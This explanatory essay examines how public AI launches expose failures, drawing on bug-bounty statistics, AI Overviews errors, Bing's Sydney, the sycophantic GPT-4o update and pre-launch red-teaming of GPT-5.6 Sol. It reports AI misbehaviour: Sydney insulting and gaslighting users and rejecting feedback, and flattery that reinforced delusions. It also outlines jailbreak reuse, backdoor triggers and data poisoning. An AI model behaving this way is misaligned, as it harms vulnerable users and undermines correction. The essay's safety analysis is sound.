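A second person independently reported only about 9% of the faults in the finished versions of the browsers. That figure might have been higher if the developers had taken longer to repair the faults, but it still fits the idea that different people find different faults.

Atefi and colleagues studied skilled bug hunters, as did Maillart and colleagues. Their results are therefore a better reason to invite a hundred more outsiders to test a system than to release it to a hundred million people, most of whom will never look for a fault. A large public may include a few people with the right knowledge to notice a fault, but a company could also try to find some of them before release, for example by hiring a tester who speaks Welsh.

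But it can be hard to get outsiders interested before a launch. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported faults affecting finished releases, while 198 reported faults affecting only the development versions. The rewards were no higher for faults in the finished releases. People may care more about breaking a product that others use. That would fit the suggestion that Amazon's researchers took more interest in Fable 5 once customers had it.

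### Attackers don't rely on luck

The probability formula treats every conversation as a random draw, but somebody trying to jailbreak a model can learn from each refusal. A four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 combinations, so a thief guessing at random will usually need thousands of tries, while one who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 40. A skilled attacker might likewise need only an afternoon to find a fault that would come up once in a million ordinary conversations.

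In FAR.AI's tests, combinations guided by experts produced at least six times as many universal jailbreaks as random ones on both of the models it broke, though this is only a fair comparison if both approaches had a similar number of attempts.

Red-teamers also search deliberately, so deliberate searching can't be the whole reason the public finds faults they miss. Red-teamers usually work from a list of harms that worry the developer, and they stop when the contract ends. Members of the public may want fame, revenge, a laugh, or the forbidden answer itself, and they can continue as long as they like. Microsoft's testers had worried about ugly subjects, but the pranksters who attacked Tay wanted funny screenshots, and telling it to "repeat after me" was an easy way to get them.

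Outsiders who hunt for bugs don't look in quite the same places as attackers. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium faults that attackers had exploited, and all affected finished releases, compared with 79% of the faults that outsiders reported. In Firefox, 62.5% of the 18 exploited faults were rated critical, compared with 26% of those outsiders reported. The samples are small, and an attack may itself lead the developer to rate a fault as more severe, but the differences suggest that a bounty with the usual rewards doesn't fully reproduce what attackers will do.

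A developer can also use a computer to search for bad behaviour, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, but miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place.

Attackers also copy each other. The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but once someone posts a working jailbreak on social media, thousands of people can try the same prompt. A fault that would have occurred ten times a day by chance could then occur thousands of times, so an estimate of failures based on ordinary use may be far too low.

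### Does new software get a honeymoon?

Research on conventional software suggests that attackers might need time to find flaws in a new release. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, web browsers and server software, between 1999 and 2007. It measured how long it took for someone to publish the first exploitable security flaw in each release, and then how long the second took.

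In 62% of the releases, the wait for the first security flaw was longer than the wait between the first and second. Clark and colleagues called this early quiet period the honeymoon. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, with a range from one day to over three years, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Engineers would normally expect the first flaw to come quickly, because a new release still has all its easy bugs, and ordinary bugs do follow that pattern.

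Their explanation is that attackers need time to get to know a program. Of the first flaws found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions. If those flaws had been easy to find, somebody would presumably have found them in the version that introduced them. The wait for the first flaw also tended to be shorter, relative to the wait for the second, when the first flaw was in old code that attackers had already had a chance to study.

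Attackers sometimes had no work to do, because about 21% of the flaws inherited from older versions were already public when the new version came out. On the day Microsoft officially released Windows 7, it was vulnerable to several viruses written for Windows XP.

Security companies claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within one day of release and Grok 4 within two, far short of the 110-day honeymoon. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because those launches are known for their quick jailbreaks. Clark and colleagues also counted only flaws that someone had shown how to exploit in practice, while a jailbreak claim may need little more than a screenshot. But if familiarity ends a honeymoon, there is good reason to expect a short one for a new chatbot, because attackers type ordinary sentences into it, as they did with the last one, and don't have to learn a new program.

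An attacker can also reuse old methods, as NeuralTrust did with GPT-5 and Grok 4. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks also came from techniques that were already public. This resembles the Windows 7 case, except that the methods worked on models from different companies, which don't share code. Perhaps the methods work on all of them because the companies train their models in similar ways, but the tests don't establish that.

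Maillart and colleagues found that most discoveries in bug-bounty programmes came within weeks of launch. The rate then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so ten times as long after launch, researchers were finding bugs at about 40% of the earlier rate. This early burst need not contradict the honeymoon, because much of the software was probably not new when its bounty began. The reward was new, and it drew a crowd of experienced people to a familiar kind of target on a particular date. The launch of a major chatbot is probably more like the start of a bounty than the release of an unfamiliar program, even though the model itself is new.

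Old jailbreaks take little effort to try, so developers can test them before release, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6 Astra. If every developer did this thoroughly, launch-day attackers would have to invent new methods, and the next models might go longer before someone jailbreaks them. These tests wouldn't help the customer who asks about laburnum in Welsh, because she isn't using a jailbreak.

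## Which failures does a crowd notice, and which does it miss?

A crowd quickly notices obviously absurd answers. It often misses answers that only an expert would know are wrong, and harms that build up over months. Some faults are almost impossible for a crowd to notice because no single user sees enough to tell that anything is wrong.

The public finds a failure only if it occurs, somebody recognises and reports it, and somebody able to act believes the report. All of this happened with Marrow's laburnum answer, partly because the customer knew enough about the plant to be alarmed.

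A bad answer leads to a useful report only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. Suppose one user in ten recognises a chatbot's mistake, one in twenty of those reports it, and the company believes half of the reports. Then 1,000 bad answers produce two or three useful reports. If only one user in a thousand can recognise the mistake, each useful report takes about 40,000 bad answers. With more users, the chatbot would reach that number sooner, but the number would stay the same.

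### Glue on pizza

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. Google opened them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. About a week later, according to Quartz, users began sharing screenshots of strange answers, including advice to add glue to pizza and to eat one rock a day.

Nobody needs training to recognise that sort of mistake, and people enjoy sharing it. Google could also check a report by running the same search.

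In *AI Overviews*, a blog post of 30 May, Google vice president Liz Reid wrote that the company had tested the feature extensively by red-teaming it, trying samples of typical queries, and running it on some real search traffic. But she wrote that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" with many novel searches.

The novelty of the searches probably mattered more than the millions of people searching. Practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries would have missed it. Google also suspected that people had designed some of the nonsensical searches to produce errors. A few dozen testers told to ask silly questions might have found the same weakness, although Google's red-teamers evidently didn't find it or didn't think it mattered.

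The rock answer is a poor guide to what most people saw, since hardly anyone would have asked the question. It was still a good clue to the cause of the failure. Few websites discuss eating rocks seriously, and the overview linked to a satirical article on the subject that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google responded with more than a dozen changes, such as limiting the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts. Those changes should have improved answers to many questions that nobody had posted about.

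### Faked screenshots and Google's own figure

Reid wrote that people had also shared a very large number of faked screenshots. Some seemed to show Google giving dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but she said those overviews never appeared.

Quartz reported Reid's denial, but the same article described a viral answer that encouraged a depressed user towards suicide. Reid didn't mention that answer specifically, so it isn't certain that it was fake. A fake can evidently spread as widely as a real failure, and it gives a company a reason to doubt the next honest report.

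Google advised anyone who came across such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This works only until Google changes the answer. After that, repeating the search can't distinguish a genuine screenshot from a fake one.

Google reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This figure doesn't measure how often the summaries were wrong, because it covers only content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules, and a summary can be wrong without breaking them. It also includes only the violations Google found, and it counts each unique query once, so a violation on a popular query counts the same as one on a query that a single person made.

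Outsiders have trouble producing a better figure. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports Google's objections to a study that tested AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. Google said that the study used one AI to grade another, and that the questions were known to contain many errors and didn't reflect what people search for. These are reasonable complaints about the method, but outside researchers don't have Google's data on real searches.

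### Wrong answers that look right

In January 2026, about twenty months after the launch, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) describes a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. Doctors often recommend the opposite, and following the summary's advice could make patients worse.

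The newspaper also searched for the normal range for liver blood tests. The summary gave ranges but didn't mention that they depend on things like age, sex and ethnicity. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, said in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’* that the summaries also lacked a warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

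Patients could hardly have reported these mistakes, since anyone who knew the right answer wouldn't have needed to search for it. Journalists had to go looking for errors, and health experts had to judge what they found. Nobody seems to know how long these particular answers had been appearing, so the twenty months are only an upper limit on how long they took to discover.

Google did not fully accept the findings. It told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", as Search Engine Journal reported, and that its clinicians had found the information was not inaccurate in many instances. The two sides may partly have been judging different things, since a list of numbers can be accurate for some patients and still mislead others.

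Google nevertheless removed the overviews for two of the liver searches. Summaries still appeared when reporters typed "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), and Google said it was reviewing those too. So even when a report leads to action, the fix may cover only the wording that somebody happened to test. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) describes a ruling five months later that gave Google a stronger reason to take such reports seriously.

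Public records of AI failures can make this evidence look more plentiful than it is. The OECD's AI incident monitor logged the Guardian's findings as *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. The entry helps people find the story, but it isn't a second discovery, and a monitor that works this way will leave out any failures that journalists miss.

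Some health failures go unrecorded even when someone ends up in hospital. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him and caused paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors had treated him for days before they learned he had used ChatGPT. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

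About a third of American adults were using AI for health information or advice by March 2026. DeVerna and colleagues point out that officials can combine reports about a faulty drug until they see a pattern, while normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect the conversation with a diagnosis that comes months too late. The problem is probably worse outside English, because answers in other languages are substantially less accurate and the people who rely on them often have less access to a doctor who could correct the errors.

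### Harms that build up slowly

A chatbot can also harm someone over weeks of conversation in which no single reply looks shocking. It may agree a little too readily that a user's neighbours are spying on them, or tell a lonely person that nobody else understands them. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it excessively flattering in April 2025, users noticed within days because the flattery was so crude. Gentler flattery is harder to recognise as a fault, particularly for the person receiving it.

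In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The team, half of whom worked at Anthropic, had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 like these.

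Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude's answers seem to reveal advice they regret following, but not false beliefs they still hold. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings were lower than average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, often by sending a message it had written and then regretting it.

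These harms took much longer than the pizza glue to become widely known. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard hypothesized in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2024 and 2025 the press widely covered teenage suicides involving chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, some alleging delusions and dependency. In December, three years after ChatGPT's public release, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards.

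Much of the reporting came from families, journalists and lawyers, often after something terrible had happened. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues had to recruit people through a survey and a support group. They obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who showed signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The participants had come forward because they or their families believed a chatbot had harmed them, so the figure doesn't establish how common such conversations are. The team also didn't compare them with ordinary users' conversations.

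### What did OpenAI's figures measure?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for its whole user base in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
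|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI wrote definitions of the signs, had mental health experts review them, and looked for matching conversations. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

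Rare conditions are hard to count, even with a good detector. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about ten people by mistake and at most seven correctly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote but did not give its detector's error rates.

The first two rows also describe users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Any population of 800 million includes many people in crisis, and some of them may have found the chatbot helpful. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the reported cases of "AI-associated psychosis" cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

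OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. The previous version behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the new version 92% of the time. OpenAI graded the answers with its own automatic system. When clinicians judged answers from different models, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what counts as a failure in these conversations.

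Almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

### Why can't more users find slow harms sooner?

A bigger launch produces more conversations, but not longer ones. Ten million people who each use a chatbot for a day won't notice a failure that appears only after one person has used it for three months.

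In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how much conversation length matters. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm. They replayed each stretch up to one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and had another model judge that reply. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included.

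When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the shorter history and 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages. The chatbot's earlier bad replies set a pattern for it to follow, but that didn't explain the whole effect of length. After the team controlled for those replies, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points.

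Newer models often did much better than older ones. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, against about 50% for GPT-4o. These rates are far higher than an average user would encounter, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly. The model that judged the replies also agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time. Every model tested failed in some way, and a tester who stops after a few messages could easily miss the failures that come later.

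OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages.

A developer can replay old conversations with a new model before releasing it, as Moore, Mock and colleagues did. This saves months of waiting, although the user's messages stay the same whatever the new model writes.

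### Failures that no single user can see

Suppose Marrow decides whether to refund customers for dead plants. It approves 50% of requests from men and 47% of identical requests from women. A woman who is denied a refund sees only her own result, so she can't know that Marrow might have approved the same request from a man.

Somebody with the records could find the bias, but would need a lot of them. If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, the number of requests needed from each group is roughly:

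n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 50% and 47%, n is about 4,350, or 8,700 requests in total. If Marrow gets 200 refund requests a day, half of them from women, collecting that many would take about six weeks.

The public supplies the data here but can't read them. The company could find the bias before launch, without the public's data, if somebody thought of checking. It could send Marrow thousands of invented complaints in pairs that differ only in the customer's name.

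Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the share with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose, especially from about June 2025. Individual users couldn't have noticed this rise without access to the records. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

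A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, is even harder to find. The person who planted it knows the trigger but does not want to report it. If the trigger is a random string of eight letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Even if ten million conversations a day each included a different string, the public would need 57 years to try them all.

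Someone could plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. DeVerna and colleagues describe a simpler use of data poisoning, in which people publish false health claims on websites, hoping that models will absorb them during training. Such a claim needs no trigger, so ordinary users would encounter it, but they might well believe it.

Attackers who find a jailbreak also recognise the failure, but some keep it secret. The developer may still notice suspicious activity on the attackers' accounts, unless the attackers run a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers.

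### What does silence after a launch mean?

If nobody reports a fault in the first week, how much safer should the developer feel? It depends on how likely a report would have been if the fault existed. Call that chance q, and let p be the developer's estimate, before launch, of the chance that the fault exists. If there has been no report, the estimate should become:

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose p is 50%. An answer as ridiculous as the pizza glue might have a 95% chance of being reported within a week, so a week without reports should reduce the developer's estimate to about 5%. A harm that takes months to develop might have a 2% chance of being reported in the first week, so a week without reports would reduce the estimate only to 49.5%. These values of q are invented, but the gap between them seems realistic.

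A lack of reports about slow harms is stronger evidence of their absence after a year than after a week, provided that somebody is collecting reports. DeVerna and colleagues propose that users should have a right to retrieve their own health conversations, and that authorities should gather and investigate harmful ones as they do bad reactions to medicines. In November 2026 Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined other health charities in asking the British government for safety standards and proper monitoring of how AI health information affects patients. Such monitoring would raise q for misleading medical answers because it wouldn't depend on patients spotting the mistakes. It would do very little to help detect a well-hidden backdoor, for which q stays close to zero however many people use the system and however long they use it.

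## Would a staged rollout have found the same faults with less harm?

A staged rollout would often have found the same faults with much less harm, because fewer people use the faulty version while the developer repairs it. It helps most with common faults, since a rare one can take months to appear in a small group, and few developers would wait that long before moving to the next stage. Staging also works only if the developer looks for the right kind of fault and listens to the first users. Microsoft didn't do this with Bing Chat, and OpenAI didn't with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

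### How a canary release works

Google lists three things a team needs for a canary release: a way to deploy the new version to only part of the service, a way to judge whether that version is good or bad, and a release process that acts on the result.

The team first has to choose which users get the release early. *Canary Release* describes a random sample of users as the simplest choice, though some companies start with their own employees. A random sample resembles the rest of the public more closely than employees do, because employees know the product well and may not use it as customers do.

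The size of the group is one of three compromises in the "triangle of canarying", which New Relic, a company that sells monitoring software, describes from a talk by the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič. A larger group represents the public better but exposes more people to a bad version. A longer trial gives better data but delays the release, and watching more measures can catch more problems but also raises more false alarms.

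The first stage is usually short. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says it lasts a few hours to a day. The sample is large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or a delay of 200 milliseconds, but too small to reveal subtler changes, which the company looks for later, when the release reaches 10%, 50% and 100% of users.

During each stage, the team compares the canary group with a control group that still has the old version. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends watching response times, errors and how much of the system's capacity is in use. The tool turns the results into a score, and the guide suggests 95 as a starting point for a pass and 75 as the threshold for a marginal result. If the canary fails, the team rolls its users back to the old version, which is usually quick because everyone else is still using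 it.

According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. That is a substantial benefit, but three quarters of incidents would remain.

These measures suit software that fails visibly, so they would have missed Marrow's laburnum answer. A canary release of a chatbot also needs measures that depend on what the chatbot wrote, such as how often users complain or a safety classifier flags a reply.

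### Looking for a one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, and would have ten million conversations a day if it were released to everyone. One dangerous answer in ten leads to a report, and the fix takes two days, during which people keep using the chatbot.

If the developer releases the model to everyone, it will give about ten dangerous answers a day, and the first report will come after about one day. If the developer releases it to a random 1% of users, it will give one dangerous answer every ten days, and the first report will come after about 100 days.

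A staged rollout and a full public release both lead to an average of ten dangerous answers, up to and including the first one reported. Staging spreads this harm over a longer time but doesn't reduce it.

The repair is different. Over two days, a full release would produce another 20 dangerous answers, while the 1% stage would produce 0.2. In general, if s is the share of the public with access, N the number of conversations a day at full scale, f the failure rate, r the chance that someone reports a failure, and D the number of days the repair takes:

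expected days to the first report = 1 / (s × N × f × r)

expected failures in total = 1/r + s × N × f × D

The share s appears only in the second half of the total. The table compares the rare failure with one that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

| Failure rate | Release | Average time to first report | Failures up to the report | Failures during repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Everyone | 1 day | 10 | 20 |
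| One in a million | 1% | 100 days | 10 | 0.2 |
| One in a thousand | Everyone | About 1.4 minutes | 10 | 20,000 |
| One in a thousand | 1% | 2.4 hours | 10 | 200 |

A staged rollout is clearly worthwhile for the common failure, because it prevents nearly 20,000 dangerous answers and delays discovery by less than three hours. For the rare failure, it prevents about 20 and delays discovery by more than three months.

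Few companies would keep a product at 1% for 100 days. If the developer waits a week and then releases the chatbot to everyone, the first stage has only about a 7% chance of producing a report of the rare failure. The expected total is about 29 dangerous answers, compared with 30 for an immediate full release. A short first stage therefore gives almost no protection against a failure this rare.

A fast rollback can prevent much of the harm that a small first group would prevent. If the developer could return all users to a safe earlier version within an hour of the first report, even a full release would add only about 0.4 dangerous answers after the discovery.

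Waiting can also do harm if the old version is worse. If it gives dangerous answers twice as often as the new one, keeping 99% of users on it for 100 days would cause about 990 extra dangerous answers while preventing about 20 during the repair. Staging is safest when the old version works well and people can easily wait for the new one.

### What if the first group is different?

The arithmetic holds only if the first group resembles the public. A random 1% of Marrow's customers should include about 1% of those who write in Welsh, so the laburnum fault could still appear, though it would take longer. If the company began with its shops in Kent, it might never find the fault. Microsoft had a similar problem with XiaoIce, whose friendly users in China were a poor guide to how people would treat Tay on Twitter.

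For a staged rollout to expose a jailbreak, the early group also has to include someone who would find it. Suppose 200 members of the public could find a particular jailbreak and would bother to look for it. A random 1% of the public would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. With only 20 such people, the chance of including none would be 82%.

Attackers may join a waiting list or open several accounts to get in early, so they could easily make up a larger share of early volunteers than of users after a full release. But someone who wants attention may see little point in breaking a version that few people have. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how famous the product is.

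A published jailbreak can also spread, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. If people copied one 1,000 times a day after a full release and the repair took two days, they would use it 2,000 times, compared with only about 20 times at the 1% stage. Copying therefore strengthens the case for staging, provided that people in the first group don't share their access.

Finally, a staged rollout reduces harm only if the developer acts on the first reports from the small group. Otherwise, it just postpones the harm until the full release.

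### Bing Chat's early warning

Microsoft had a warning of this kind before it launched Bing Chat, a search engine chatbot code-named Sydney. The company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023).

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to understand and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

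Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, found that this thread showed the same misbehaviour people had recently seen in the new Bing, including arguing and gaslighting. Sydney also told the user that it did not need or want her feedback. The forum has since closed, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a limited preview on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). Anyone could try sample queries and join a waiting list for full access, and Microsoft planned to expand the preview to millions of people within weeks. The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose soon published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney.

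Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A reader of Marcus's newsletter quoted a longer version of the tweet, in which Parakhin said the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). If that version is accurate, Microsoft wasn't looking for rudeness during the trial.

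Microsoft told Futurism that the earlier feature used older models. Microsoft (2023) said that April that the launched version used several technologies, including OpenAI's GPT-4. It isn't public which model wrote the November replies, so the trial may have tested a rather different system. But the replies were similar enough that Microsoft should probably have checked whether the new system had the same problem.

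If the two sets of replies count as the same failure, the first public report came 11 weeks before the launch. In that case, a small group was enough to find the fault. One forum post is easy to miss, and Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing it. She was less willing to forgive them for not expecting a chatbot to misbehave, given what had happened to Tay.

### Did the Bing preview work?

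The preview exposed the fault quickly. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first seven days, that Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company hadn't intended in chat sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

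Microsoft wrote that most people wouldn't encounter the wrong tone because it took a lot of prompting to provoke. It also reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI-powered answers were a thumbs up. That was reassuring about the answers people rated, but Bing could easily have received those ratings and still had a few appalling conversations, especially if people rated search results more often than two-hour chats.

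On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Microsoft said in the announcement, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had more than 50 messages.

The limit was a quick but crude fix. It stopped all long conversations, including harmless ones, without making the model any better at them. Microsoft relaxed it over the following months. By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

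Microsoft later said that its internal testing wouldn't typically find problems in such long sessions, and that it had opened the preview to find unusual uses like these. That is a good reason to test with outsiders, but a weaker reason to use very many of them. Fifteen questions and their answers make 30 messages, so conversations long enough to cause trouble must have been at least as common as the 1% with more than 50 messages. Among 1,000 ordinary conversations, at least ten would probably have been long enough. A few testers asked to argue with Bing for an afternoon would have produced plenty of long conversations.

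The preview also grew very fast for a trial. Two weeks after the launch, Microsoft had let in more than a million people in 169 countries, according to *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*, and it was still adding more every day. The waiting list limited exposure a little, but nothing suggests that Microsoft paused admissions when the chatbot began insulting people, even though being able to stop is the main advantage of a staged release.

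### The GPT-4o update that passed its A/B test

OpenAI used a more careful process than this when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version first went through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on trials by in-house experts. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users.

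The April update's automatic test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

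The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

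OpenAI took two days to release the faulty version to everyone and about four more to withdraw it fully. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The number who talked to the faulty version isn't public, but even one in ten would be 50 million people.

OpenAI's A/B test probably missed the sycophancy because it mainly measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The size of the test probably wasn't the problem, since sycophancy seems to have been common enough that even a small group would have seen it constantly. If 55% of users prefer a flattering version, a larger test will only make the developer more certain that it is an improvement.

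OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to check the result. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

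Full release may have helped expose the fault because people could post examples and recognise a pattern. A user in an A/B test may not know that she has a new version, and can't see that thousands of others are getting the same extravagant compliments. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves what had happened.

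OpenAI may not have needed to release the update to everyone to find the problem. Its expert testers had already noticed something, and a few hundred volunteers who knew they were testing a new version might have described the problem in words. OpenAI now plans to add an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users can give direct feedback before launch. It has also promised to block a launch over worrying behaviour even if the A/B test looks good.

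### GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch

Limited access worked much better for finding jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the model generally available in July 2026, after first offering it to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Specialist testers had been attacking its safeguards since at least early June.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms the second-hand report that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken the model. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to make the model less capable.

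Unlike members of the public, these attackers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the AI system that monitored conversations, and the safety classifiers' verdicts on each attempt. Their times therefore don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need, but they show how much a developer can learn from a few experts if it gives them enough help.

OpenAI gave similar access to four private red-teaming organisations from 3 June, more than a month before it published the system card on 9 July. It says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also worked on the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. So the limited tests found serious faults with little or no harm to the public, though they didn't find all of them.

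The system card also shows how a developer can check a repair before launch. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automatic search and tried it on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

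That is a good result for one attack. A slightly different attack might still work, and the institute's repeated successes suggest that some did. But while only testers know about a jailbreak, the developer can spend days repairing it with very little harm, because thousands of strangers aren't copying it.

### Replaying yesterday's conversations

OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave with ordinary users without giving them access to it. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allowed this use of their data, and had the new model write its own version of the last reply. An automated system then checked these replies for forbidden content.

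The test predicted, for example, that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break OpenAI's policy on harassment. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with what had happened. The typical error was a factor of 1.2.

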